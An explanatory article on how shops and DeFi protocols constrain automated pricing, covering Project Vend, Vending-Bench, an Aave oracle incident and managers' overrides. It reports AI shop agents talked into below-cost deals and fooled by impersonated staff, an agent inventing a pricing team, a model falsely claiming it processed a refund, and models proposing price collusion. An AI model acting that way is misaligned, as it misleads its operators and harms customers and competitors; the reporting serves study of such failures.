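An instructed limit like this is easy to add, and it can cover cases that are hard to put into a formula, such as a customer who deserves a discount because an order arrived broken. But the model receives both the instructions and the customers' messages as text, and bases its answer on all of it. A persuasive customer may persuade the model to break the limit, and then nothing else prevents the sale. An enforced limit is part of the surrounding software, which rejects a forbidden price whatever the model writes. An operator can also enforce a limit by withholding a tool,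 which is a function the model calls to act outside the conversation, for example to change a price at the till or pay a supplier.

Much of the evidence on how the two kinds of limit work in shops comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that lets language models run small businesses and reports what happens.

### Project Vend in 2025

In spring 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month as part of *Project Vend*, a collaboration with Andon Labs. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The model chose the stock and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler, but the model could set prices and grant discounts by itself. The published part of its instructions included a goal of making a profit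 and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, but no minimum price.

The shop lost money. One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others asked for metal cubes too, and the model quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when the model bought a lot of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Customers also talked it into issuing discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a cube. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. The model announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

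It also missed chances to charge more. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit, and it did not accept an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and added machines in New York and London. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's December report on this phase, states that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The agent now had customer records, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. Its inventory system always showed what each item had cost. It was instructed to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. It still could not pay suppliers, so it had to go through a person for every purchase.

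Anthropic also gave the shop agent a supervisor, a second agent that acted as CEO. The CEO agent announced that it had to approve all financial decisions and that no price could have a margin under 50%. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But while the CEO agent refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment, it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. These cost the shop the whole revenue from a sale, while a discount usually costs only part of it. Anthropic noted that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

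### Which changes helped

Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to the required procedures and the research tools, and suspects that the CEO agent did more harm than good. That may be right, but the experiment cannot separate the causes, because the changes overlapped, the model improved at the same time, and Anthropic had no unchanged shop for comparison. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing for deals. Human sign-off on purchases is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the first agent could not pay real suppliers either.

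Showing the agent its costs is the change that most directly addresses selling at a loss. An agent about to charge $30 for an item now sees that the shop paid $40 for it, but seeing the cost does not stop it from making the sale. The research procedure was also an instruction, although Anthropic describes it as forcing the agent to follow procedures. The company added no new safeguards against manipulation, and staff still tried to buy gold bars below the market price.

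The system did worse when Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test it. Futurism reports that the shop and CEO agents started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

### A $1 truck and a $5 laptop

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. *Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) says that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened. A common mistake was granting discounts against explicit instructions.

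One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.0, launched a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders, and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold $50 of store credit for $1. Another customer bought a thousand of these credits, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 bill with the credit he had just bought, which Andon Labs counts as a loss of $49,000. The agent estimated that the happy-hour orders would have cost about $493,000 to fill and brought in $40. It cancelled the orders after someone questioned whether the offer was viable and the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance. Anthropic began its second phase with this model, so the switch to it cannot alone explain the later improvement.

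In another case, people created Slack profiles identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to agree to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The company never placed an order, because an enforced limit still required a person to complete every purchase.

A model's own account of its limits is poor evidence that they exist. When an Andon Labs founder asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, who made sure that prices were fair, the agent made up a pricing team with four named members and said that the team reviewed every change.

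### Simulated shops and the 2026 stores

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that in the second version, each model runs the business for a simulated year, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and handles refund requests. A model's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

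Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,017.59 in early 2026, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro's $5,478.16, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. In a test reported that summer, three models ran competing vending machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This figure may not be comparable with the earlier scores because the models were competing.

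These profits came partly from conduct that a shop owner would want to forbid. Opus 4.6 told a customer that it had processed a refund when it had not. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the later Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less. In one run it declined to fix prices because this was risky and "probably against the rules". But in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to propose price collusion. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing might break US antitrust law but later made similar proposals. An operator who relies on instructions therefore has to test them again with every new model, even a more capable one, whereas a price floor in code works the same way after an upgrade.

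Other simulations compare models with simpler or better-informed methods. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had each of five models run 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, and four did worse than a rule-based program for managing stock. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in a simulated supermarket. Only a few lasted the full 180 days, and even the best ended far behind a reference policy that had information the models lacked.

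Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, in April 2026, and that an AI agent decides what it sells and how much to charge. SFist (2026) says that the agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, was told to make a profit and spend less than $100,000, although the founders did not expect the shop to be lucrative. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in the agent's name, says that the agent makes most decisions, including prices, without human input and takes strategic uncertainties to "the Board". The post was a reply to sceptics, one of whom had asked for logs showing which decisions people had made, but its general description does not let an outsider check any particular price.

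Andon Labs' café in Stockholm uses an agent based on Google's Gemini. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that by early May the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. The agent's best-known mistakes concern stock, such as ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove, according to Andon Labs' account quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026).

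Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson is more positive about the original office machine. In June 2026 he told *Fortune* that he doubted people could do much better, but the article, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), gives no profit figures. In a trial for the magazine, an agent rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery that claimed official approval for a forbidden order. It also lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they were not.

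### One discount request, with and without a check

Suppose a tungsten cube costs the shop $60 and sells for $90. (These figures are invented.) The owner wants a margin of at least 20%, where the margin is the share of the price left after paying for the item. With a cost c and a minimum margin m, the lowest permitted price is

lowest price = c / (1 − m)

or 60/0.8 = $75. A customer asks for 40% off, says that a manager has already agreed, and promises to buy ten more cubes next month. The discounted price would be $54, which is $6 below cost.

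If the margin rule appears only in the instructions, the model may well refuse the discount. But it may also decide that ten future sales justify an exception and change the price, in which case the checkout will charge $54. If the rule is in the checkout software, the model can send the same price, but the program looks up the cost, calculates the $75 floor and rejects the change, so the cube's price stays at $90. The program never processes the customer's message, so the story about the manager has no effect. The model may still have promised the customer $54 in the conversation, and the shop then has to deal with the complaint.

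Writing the rule in code also forces the owner to be exact. For a 50% margin on a cube that costs $60, the formula requires a price of at least $120, but someone who thinks of a margin as a markup on cost would charge $90.

Anthropic's two accounts of Project Vend don't mention such a check, so the argument for it is based on how it works, not on a measured improvement.

### What the margin check misses

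The check compares one price with one recorded cost, and a shop can lose money in ways that this comparison does not cover.

| Case | Check's floor | Result | Effect on the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube offered at $54 | $75 | Rejected | No loss |
| Cube offered at $54, but the records put its cost at $40 | $50 | Accepted | Loses $6 |
| 100 customers each get $15 off | $75 | All accepted | Earns $1,500 instead of $3,000 |
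| Customer pays $90 and later gets a $50 refund | $75 | Sale accepted | Loses $20 |

A margin requirement leaves room for some error in the recorded cost. The floor covers the true cost as long as the recorded cost is at least 1 − m times the true cost, or $48 for the cube. Larger errors are most likely with special orders, because the agent may quote a price before anyone has bought the item. If the agent can edit the cost records, it can unintentionally lower its own floor. An operator can avoid this by taking costs only from paid invoices. For special orders, the person who approves the purchase can compare the supplier's bill with the customer's payment.

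The hundred discounts are harder to stop because each one is permitted. If the agent gives the largest allowed discount to every customer who asks, the price floor becomes the usual price. A weekly cap on total discounts would limit the loss. Aldridge and Krawciw proposed a similar rolling ceiling on combined consequences.

Refunds and store credits need separate limits. Otherwise, an agent that tends to favor customers can switch to them when it can no longer cut prices. Refunds tripled in a similar way under Anthropic's CEO agent. Some deals also bypass the checkout. For example, Anthropic's agents were ready to agree in advance on a price for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

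The check also does not catch prices that are too high. In the competitive Vending-Bench test, GPT-5.6 Sol and its two rivals bought drinks for $1.50 and agreed to charge at least $2.15, but Sol then cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). Both prices leave a margin of about 30%, so a 20% rule would allow both. A price ceiling would limit what customers pay, but someone would still have to read the agents' messages to discover the agreement. Andon Labs uses other language models to help with this on its real machines, but acknowledges that they see only short stretches of conversation and often cannot verify whether an agent is telling the truth.

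## What happens to a proposal that breaks a limit

The checkout program in the tungsten cube example rejects a price below the floor, so the old price stays in force. It could instead clamp the price to the floor, approach the new price in several permitted steps, or send the proposal to a person. Each response can fail differently, and the software that made the proposal needs to receive the outcome. In March 2026, a program on Aave clamped one of its own proposals and triggered forced sales of about $27 million in collateral.

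### Reject, clamp, spread or escalate

Rejection suits proposals far outside the limits, because these are probably faulty. Suppose Moonwell had limited each price change to 10%. Rejecting its faulty price of $1.12 would have left the token at about $2,200. Clamping it would have cut the price to $1,980, and every repeat of the faulty update would have taken off another 10%. Someone who saw only the $1,980 might also have thought the market had fallen.

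Rejection works badly when the software is right and the current value is wrong. If a savings rate is 5%, the right rate is 10% and the step limit is 4 points, software that keeps proposing 10% never moves the rate. The check has to report the rejection, the limit that the proposal broke and the current rate, so that the software can propose 9% instead. A rejected proposal should also not restart the minimum interval, or a run of bad proposals would block good ones.

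Clamping moves the rate to 9% straight away, but the software has to record 9%, not the 10% it proposed. This matters most for models that learn from results. In the earlier boots example, the optimiser proposed cutting the price from €160 to €110, and the check clamped it to €140. Suppose weekly sales then rise from 100 pairs to 120. If the sales records contain the proposed price, the model will learn that a 31% price cut raised sales by 20%, when the actual cut was 12.5%. It will then underestimate how strongly customers respond to discounts.

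An operator can also store the target and approach it over several updates. Under Sky's limits, a rise from 2% to 12% takes three updates, the last 32 hours after the first. By then the target may be out of date, and if it was wrong to begin with, each update adds to the error. The software therefore needs to keep a record of the remaining updates and be able to cancel them. Otherwise it may issue a new target while another program is still working through the old one.

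Escalation helps with cases the designer did not foresee, but some value has to apply while a person decides. If the old value stays, escalation has the same effect as a rejection until someone responds, which may take from Friday evening until Monday. The software should treat the proposal as pending during that time and then receive the person's decision, including any different number the person chose.

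An operator can combine these responses, for example by clamping proposals that slightly exceed a limit, rejecting those that exceed it several times over, and notifying a person in both cases.

### Integrator windup

When a limit cuts a controller's output and the controller gets no signal of the cut, the result is what control engineers call integrator windup. An integrator adds up past errors, so a small error that persists eventually leads to a large correction. If a room stays too cold, the controller keeps raising the power it requests from the heater. Once the heater is at full power, further increases have no effect, but the sum of errors keeps growing. When the room reaches the right temperature, the heater stays at full power until errors in the other direction have cancelled the excess, so the room overheats.

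The same can happen to an interest rate. Suppose a rate starts at 5% and has a ceiling of 10% (these figures are invented). A controller raises its proposed rate by one point each day that borrowers have taken more than a target share of a pool, and lowers it by one point each day that they have taken less. If borrowing stays above the target for 20 days, the rate reaches the ceiling on day 5, but the proposal keeps rising to 25%. If borrowing then drops below the target, the proposal takes 15 days to return to 10%. The rate first falls on the sixteenth day, and until then borrowers pay the maximum rate even though demand is low.

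The fault lies in the number from which the controller starts. It computes

next proposal = last proposal + adjustment

when it should compute

next proposal = value in force + adjustment

With the second rule, the rate falls to 9% on the first day of low demand. Engineers call such corrections anti-windup. Another version stops adding up errors while the output is at its limit.

A program that recalculates each proposal from market data, as LlamaRisk's controller for bond-like tokens does, has no running total that could keep building up while a limit blocks its changes. But it can still make the related mistake of acting as if its whole request had taken effect. The program on Aave changed one number only as far as the limit allowed, but set a second number as if the first had changed in full.

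### The cap on the price of wstETH

The incident concerned wstETH, a token issued through the staking service Lido. Its holders have locked up ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to help run the network and earn rewards. As the rewards accumulate, one wstETH can be exchanged for slowly increasing amounts of stETH, a token worth about as much as ether. Aave multiplies this exchange ratio by the price of ether to value wstETH as collateral.

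Someone who managed to inflate the ratio could borrow against value that did not exist. BGD Labs therefore built a price cap called CAPO (Correlated Asset Price Oracle), which limits the ratio to

cap = R × (1 + g × t)

R is a stored exchange ratio, t is the time in years since a stored timestamp, and g is the largest yearly growth allowed. Aave uses the lower of the live ratio and the cap. Chaos Labs' *[ARFC] Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles* (2025) gives g as 9.68% for wstETH and proposes that a risk oracle regularly refresh the stored numbers. The oracle would take them from some days in the past so that a brief manipulation could not affect the new reference ratio.

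If the stored ratio isn't refreshed, the cap becomes too loose, because real staking rewards are much lower than 9.68% a year. The stored ratio for wstETH was 1.1572 and dated from February 2024, according to EtherWorld's *Aave Oracle Misconfiguration Triggers 345 ETH Liquidations*. By 10 March 2026, about 25 months of permitted growth had raised the cap to roughly 1.39, while the live ratio was 1.2288. An attacker could have inflated the ratio by 13% before the cap had any effect.

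### 10 March 2026, step by step

That morning a vote by Aave's token holders took effect, authorising Chaos Labs' software to update the cap. The software made its first update about two hours later, at 11:46 UTC, according to LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026).

The software took the exchange ratio from seven days earlier, 1.2282, and meant to store it with a timestamp from the same day. The new cap would have been

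1.2282 × (1 + 0.0968 × 7/365) = 1.2305

which is slightly above the live ratio, as it should be. But the contract allowed the stored ratio to rise by at most 3% every three days, and going from 1.1572 to 1.2282 is a rise of 6.1%.

Live Bitcoin News' *Aave fixes stETH oracle bug that triggered 700k in liquidations* (2026), which draws on a thread by Chaos Labs' founder, reports that the contract refused the new ratio. The software then asked the contract for the highest ratio it would accept and submitted that, so a rejection turned into a clamp:

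1.1572 × 1.03 = 1.1919

The engineers had planned this response. If the stored ratio is fresh, the highest permitted value is close to the right one. The timestamp, however, had no matching limit, so it moved forward by two years in one go. The cap became

1.1919 × (1 + 0.0968 × 7/365) = 1.1941

Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* gives the cap as 1.1939, which implies a slightly lower growth limit. With either figure, the cap was about 2.8% below the live ratio, and Aave began to use the cap. Within one block, the recorded price of wstETH dropped from $2,534.76 to $2,462.77, while the price of ether stayed at $2,062.71.

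The formula also shows what other responses would have done that day:

| Response | Stored ratio | Age of timestamp | Cap | Compared with the live ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the whole update | 1.1572 | about 25 months | 1.39 | 13% above |
| Clamp the ratio, move the timestamp in full (the actual case) | 1.1919 | 7 days | 1.194 | 2.8% below |
| Clamp the ratio, choose a timestamp to match | 1.1919 | 122 days | 1.2305 | 0.1% above |
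| Have governance set both numbers in full | 1.2282 | 7 days | 1.2305 | 0.1% above |

Rejecting the whole update would not have hurt any borrower that day, but it would have left the cap as loose as before, and the next automatic proposal would have failed for the same reason. Spreading the change over several updates would have caused the same liquidations, because the first step caused the harm.

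The affected borrowers had pledged wstETH and borrowed ether in E-Mode, a setting that lets people borrow more when the prices of their collateral and debt normally move together. Many kept only a thin margin, and the drop was enough to liquidate anyone with a health factor below about 1.03. In about two minutes, liquidators carried out 47 liquidations across 34 accounts and took about 10,938 wstETH. All of these borrowers had been safe one block earlier. Chaos Labs had paused all its oracle updates by 13:13, and people corrected the price through the risk stewards at 15:54, a little over four hours after the faulty update. The minimum interval of three days between updates did not prevent the liquidations because a single update caused them all.

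### $27 million in liquidations, $1 million in losses

Published figures for the incident range from 317 ETH to almost $28 million because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $27.6 million | Collateral that liquidators took |
| $26.6 million | Debt that liquidators repaid |
| $21.7 million | Collateral taken in Aave's Core market alone |
| $1.03 million, or about 512 ETH | Borrowers' loss |
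| 499 ETH | Borrowers' loss without the 13 ETH that Aave kept as a fee |
| 317 ETH | Cost to Aave after recoveries |

A liquidation reduces a borrower's debt as well as their collateral, so the borrower loses only the difference between the two. For every $1,000 of debt repaid, the liquidator received collateral that Aave recorded as worth $1,010, including a 1% bonus. Since the recorded price was 2.84% too low, the collateral was actually worth 1,010/0.9716, or about $1,040, and the borrower lost about $40. On $26.6 million of debt, the loss is about $1.05 million. LlamaRisk added up the individual cases and got $760,806 from the wrong price and $266,989 from bonuses, or $1.03 million in total.

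TokenLogic's *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) counts the same losses in ether, with 382.76 ETH from the wrong price and 129.72 ETH from bonuses. TokenLogic, another company that works for the Aave DAO, put the cost to the DAO at about 359 ETH after the first recoveries, including a 1 ETH goodwill payment. A further 41.62 ETH recovered from one of the traders involved left the DAO's treasury to cover 317 ETH. The 345 ETH figure in many news reports seems to subtract Aave's own fee twice. MEXC's *How an Aave oracle failure triggered $21.7M in liquidations* (2026) presents $21.7 million as the total, but that figure matches LlamaRisk's count for the Core market, which leaves out the Prime market.

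### Two accounts of the cause

LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026), a reply to Chaos Labs on Aave's forum, blames the software outside the blockchain. The contract's 3% limit was fixed and well known, and Chaos Labs was responsible for computing updates that satisfied it. LlamaRisk points out that the failure would have occurred every time under the same conditions. A trial run on a copy of the blockchain or a simple comparison of the new cap with the live ratio would have exposed it.

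Chaos Labs first described the incident as a misalignment of settings in the contracts, not a flaw in the design of CAPO or the oracle. In replies to questions under its *Post-Mortem*, the company accepted responsibility as operator of the oracle and described an integration gap between its software and the contracts. It called the case rare because it required a stored ratio that nobody had updated for more than a year. The true ratio for wstETH changes by only 0.06% to 0.08% in a week, so with regular updates the software would never need to raise the stored ratio by 6.1%. Chaos Labs had chosen a 3% limit because it also had to work for assets that grow faster.

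The arithmetic supports one of Chaos Labs's points, that the contract treated the two numbers inconsistently. But stale ratios were common at the time. In late April, LlamaRisk (2026) proposed refreshing 21 other entries, some with snapshots more than 800 days old, and in 17 of them the stored ratio had to rise by more than 3%. Automation was meant to fix this, so the first update for an asset was the one most likely to start from an old value. CAPO's two years of reliable operation are weak evidence of how a new program that changes its settings will behave on its first run.

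LlamaRisk had an interest in the dispute too, because it was asking for the right to co-sign parameter changes. It had supported the automation in July 2025 but warned that a growth limit set too low could leave the cap below the true ratio and undervalue collateral.

The wider step limit in the original proposal, which allowed the stored ratio to change by 5% every 14 days, would not have solved the problem. After a 5% rise, the cap would still have been about 0.9% below the live ratio. Only a limit of about 6% or more would have kept the cap above the live ratio.

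### Repairs and the most extreme permitted update

To contain the damage, Chaos Labs and others cut the limit on borrowing wstETH to 1 token in each of the two markets and corrected the stored ratio by hand. Four days later, ACI and Chaos Labs' *[Direct to AIP] Re-enable wstETH Borrow Caps on Ethereum Core and Prime* (2026) proposed restoring the old limits of 180,000 and 70,000 tokens.

Chaos Labs also planned changes to the software. If reaching the target within the limits would take too many automatic updates, people would step in. If the contract restricted the ratio, the software would choose a timestamp that gave roughly the intended cap, like the 122 days in the table. It could not use the date when the ratio had actually been 1.1919, because that was more than a year earlier and, according to LlamaRisk, the contract rejects timestamps older than 180 days. The software would also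 not submit any update whose cap was below the current ratio plus a margin for expected growth. Chaos Labs' oracles stopped publishing in April, so there was little time to see whether these changes worked.

Some forum members wanted an automatic pause on liquidations after a suspicious price drop. Chaos Labs objected that the cap sometimes has to be lower than the live ratio, since an attacker may have inflated the live ratio. This is a good reason not to let the cap simply follow the market, but a weaker argument against checking updates before they take effect. If an attacker has inflated the live ratio, such a check only blocks the update and leaves the earlier cap in force.

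LlamaRisk proposed that, before token holders approve a new agent, an independent reviewer should work out and publish what would happen if the agent submitted the most extreme update its limits permit. The reviewer does not need access to the model, because the limits are public.

Going by the checks that LlamaRisk lists, the most extreme update the software could have made for wstETH was worse than the actual one. It would have left the ratio at 1.1572 and moved only the timestamp to seven days earlier. The cap would then have been 1.1593, about 5.7% below the live ratio, and borrowers with a health factor below about 1.06 would have faced liquidation. The listed checks require, among other things, that the new stored ratio is no higher than the current one. They guard against a cap that is too high, the danger CAPO was built for, but do not compare the resulting cap with the live ratio.

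### Parameters that must change together

In the faulty update, the stored ratio rose by 3%, the most the contract allowed, but the cap that Aave calculated from it fell by 14%, from about 1.39 to 1.194. Limiting each input separately does not limit a result calculated from several inputs.

Linked parameters should therefore change together or not at all. If a check refuses or reduces one of them, the program has to discard the whole update or recalculate the others to fit. A contract can also check the value that the parameters produce, which in this case is the cap. The agent contracts that Chaos Labs and BGD Labs designed allowed for such a rule.

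Interest curves have the same weakness. LlamaRisk's recommendation for USDe offset a one-point rise in the base rate with an equal cut in slope1. If a contract accepted the increase and rejected the cut, borrowers at the kink would pay an extra point that nobody had proposed. An operator can avoid this by limiting changes in the borrowing rate at a few utilization levels, as well as changes in each parameter.

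### What a record of rejections can reveal

Automatic rejections are cheap evidence that something has changed. Suppose one sound proposal in 200 breaks a limit, faulty software breaks it half the time, and the software is faulty on 1% of days. (These figures are invented.) After one rejection, the probability that the software is faulty is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005) = 50%

A second rejection on the same day would raise it to 99% if sound proposals broke the limit independently. They usually do not, because a volatile market can push many sound proposals past the limit at once.

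The pattern of rejections helps identify the cause. A faulty model is the most likely cause if the rejections begin right after a software update, or if proposals for unrelated products suddenly break limits in different directions. A limit is probably too tight if proposals exceed it slightly, mostly in volatile periods, and people later move the parameter to about the value the software proposed. The operator can count how often people make such changes before deciding whether to widen the limit.

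Stale data produces a different pattern. If a market feed has stopped, the software may repeat the same proposal while market conditions change. If the stored value is stale, the gap between it and the proposal grows slowly and steadily. The ratio of wstETH was already 1.1903 in January 2025, judging by a snapshot from another Aave market, so weekly proposals would have started to break the 3% limit around the beginning of February 2025. A dry run, in which the software makes proposals that do not take effect, could have revealed the problem a year before the first live update.

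There may have been such a warning. Rekt's *Aave*, an anonymous article, reports that the software submitted a similar mismatch about a month before the incident, when no contract was yet connected to act on it. The article attributes this to one outside observer, so it is uncertain.

The record has to contain both the original proposal and the submitted one. According to MEXC, the update that Chaos Labs' software published on the blockchain already contained the clamped ratio of about 1.1919. The intended 1.2282 became public only when the company explained the incident. A log of only the submitted values would show an update within the 3% limit.

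## When people overrule the model

A price can pass every automatic check and still be wrong, so most companies let managers override it. A manager may know something that isn't in the model's data, such as that a fashion is fading or that a hotel's chef is on leave. But managers can also be overconfident, short of time or attached to an old rule of thumb, and their overrides can then make a good price worse. A few retailers have measured whether overrides more often improve prices or worsen them.

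### Two experiments at Zalando

To find out what category managers' overrides were worth, Huelden and colleagues had Zalando discard some of them at random.

Zalando did not want to lose its best overrides, so the first experiment left them out. The researchers ranked the proposed overrides by the predicted profit margin of the manager's price relative to the algorithm's, and used only the bottom half, which covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, Zalando ignored the managers' discounts on some of these products and applied them to the others, without telling the managers.

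The researchers assigned whole groups of similar products to each condition. If one pair of boots stays at full price while a similar pair gets a discount, shoppers may switch to the cheaper pair. The discount then looks more effective than it would if both pairs had it.

The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and lasted 13 days. This time Zalando blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its predicted quality. About 7% of product-country combinations in the whole sample had an approved override.

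The table shows how blocking overrides changed the results. An asterisk marks effects that are not statistically different from zero.

| Sample | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | +35.7% | −65.2% | −60.3% | +236.5% |
| Second experiment, all products | −0.3% | −5.5% | −3.7%* | −3.6%* |
| Second experiment, products with an override | +15.4% | −39.4% | −38.1% | −12.7%* |
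| The half of these with poorer predicted overrides | +14.9% | −26.9% | −20.9% | +10.5%* |
| The half with better predicted overrides | +15.5% | −49.6% | −51.2% | −32.1% |

(The price figures convert the paper's log differences into percentages. Its text rounds the main ones to 30% and 14%.)

In the first experiment, the managers' discounts greatly increased the number of goods sold but reduced profits. Huelden and colleagues calculated the 237% increase by dividing the change in profit by the absolute value of the profit with overrides, which was negative in one half of the sample. For example, if some products lose €100 with overrides and earn €137 without them, that counts as a 237% increase. The discounts were clearly bad, but banning them would not have more than tripled Zalando's profits.

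In the second experiment, blocking overrides cut profits by 12.7% among products that had one, with a 95% confidence interval from a 29% loss to a 4% gain. Blocking the better half of the overrides cut profits by about a third, while blocking the poorer half may have raised them. The overrides were ranked using only forecasts made beforehand, so Zalando could use the ranking to block the worst ones and keep the rest.

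Neither experiment ran long enough to show what happened to the unsold stock. Category managers often cut prices because they expect to have excess stock, and a shop that sells 65% less in two weeks may need deeper discounts later.

Managers caused part of the damage by choosing one discount for all countries, which saves them time. If the boots sell well in Sweden and badly in Italy, a 35% discount in both needlessly cuts the margin in Sweden. When Zalando blocked the overrides, discounts on the same product began to vary more between countries.

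Huelden and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the good overrides worked because they exceeded the optimiser's limits, such as its maximum weekly price change. If the forecast also supports a deeper discount, only the limit prevents the optimiser from setting it. If the researchers are right, managers help partly by knowing when to relax a limit, and Zalando could look for cases where its limits are too tight.

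The ranking relies on the same forecasts as the algorithm's price, so it may give a low rank to a discount based on a trend that the forecasts miss. The ranking worked on average, but a filter built on it would block some of the overrides for which human judgment is needed.

### Knowledge and habit at other retailers

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports that merchants at a car-parts retailer reduced profitability by 5.77% on average when they overruled a data-driven decision tool. Their overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining products.

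One would expect this if merchants' knowledge matters most where the tool has little data. A new part has a short sales history, but a merchant may know which cars will soon need it. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the history already contains most of what the merchant knows, so an override mostly adds error. A company could therefore allow overrides freely for new products and ask for a reason when a manager overrules the tool on old ones.

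At the fashion chain Zara, managers' habits seem to have mattered more. IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) describes Felipe Caro and Anna Saez de Tejada Cuenca's study of seven clearance sales. In a pilot, managers who followed the software's recommended markdowns raised clearance revenue by almost 6%, and Zara introduced the software worldwide. Managers then began to ignore its recommendations, sometimes more than half the time. They cut prices that the software would have kept and made larger cuts than it recommended. Revenue was lower for managers who deviated more often.

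These managers tried to clear stock quickly because their weekly reports showed how much was left. The software was designed to maximize revenue over the whole sale, and it often recommended smaller price cuts at first. Most managers also deviated more from the recommendations when they had too many to check. Zara later gave managers clearer feedback on the revenue they had achieved, and those who had overridden the software most often began to follow its recommendations more.

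The link between deviations and revenue at Zara is weaker evidence than Zalando's experiments, because Zara's managers chose when to deviate. A manager with unpopular stock may both cut prices more and earn less, whatever the software recommends.

The pattern of overrides can help show whether managers are acting on knowledge or habit. A manager who acts on specific information should raise some prices and lower others, by amounts that differ between products. Zara's managers mostly favoured lower prices, and Zalando's applied the same discount everywhere, which suggests habit or a lack of time. The direction of Zalando's overrides is not evidence by itself, though, because its managers are only allowed to lower prices.

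People who have the right to override may also miss the worst errors. *Putting a human in the loop* describes an experiment outside pricing in which participants were less likely to change the least accurate recommendations than more accurate ones, and changed them by less when they did. Letting people adjust the advice raised their willingness to use it by 7 percentage points, but their adjustments made the final decisions worse. For rare, gross failures like Moonwell's $1.12 price, an automatic limit is safer than a person watching a screen.

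### Overrides and prices between competitors

So far the measure of success has been one company's profit or revenue. When competitors use similar software, overrides can also change the prices customers pay across the whole market.

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, had 300 participants act as sellers in two-firm markets. In each round, both sellers chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers bought from the cheaper seller if its price was 4 or less, and the sellers shared them equally if their prices were the same. Each participant played five games against changing opponents, and each game had a 95% chance of continuing after every round.

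One hundred participants set all prices themselves. Another hundred could hand their pricing to an algorithm for a whole game, with no way to intervene. The remaining hundred could take the algorithm's price as a recommendation and override it in any round.

The algorithm had learned by playing against other algorithms to keep prices high. It charged 4 if both sellers had charged 4 in the round before, or if both had charged 1. Otherwise it charged 1, which punished a competitor who had undercut it. When both sellers let it set their prices, they charged 4 in every round and earned 120 each.

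On average, 53% of participants used the algorithm when they had to give up control, and 82% when they could override it. The researchers expected the algorithm to raise prices, but it did so only in the first game and only with full delegation. The figures below are averages of the lower of the two sellers' prices.

| Condition | First game | Fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 2.52 | 3.12 |
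| Full delegation | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Recommendations with overrides | 2.09 | 2.22 |

People without an algorithm gradually learned to keep prices high together, but those who received recommendations did not, because they kept departing from the algorithm's plan. When it recommended a price of 4, participants followed it 50% to 79% of the time, depending on the game, and otherwise usually undercut. It then recommended 1 until both sellers had charged 1 in the same round, but participants rejected this advice 32% to 43% of the time, which delayed the return to 4. When both sellers used the algorithm this way, each earned about 69 per round, compared with 120 under full delegation.

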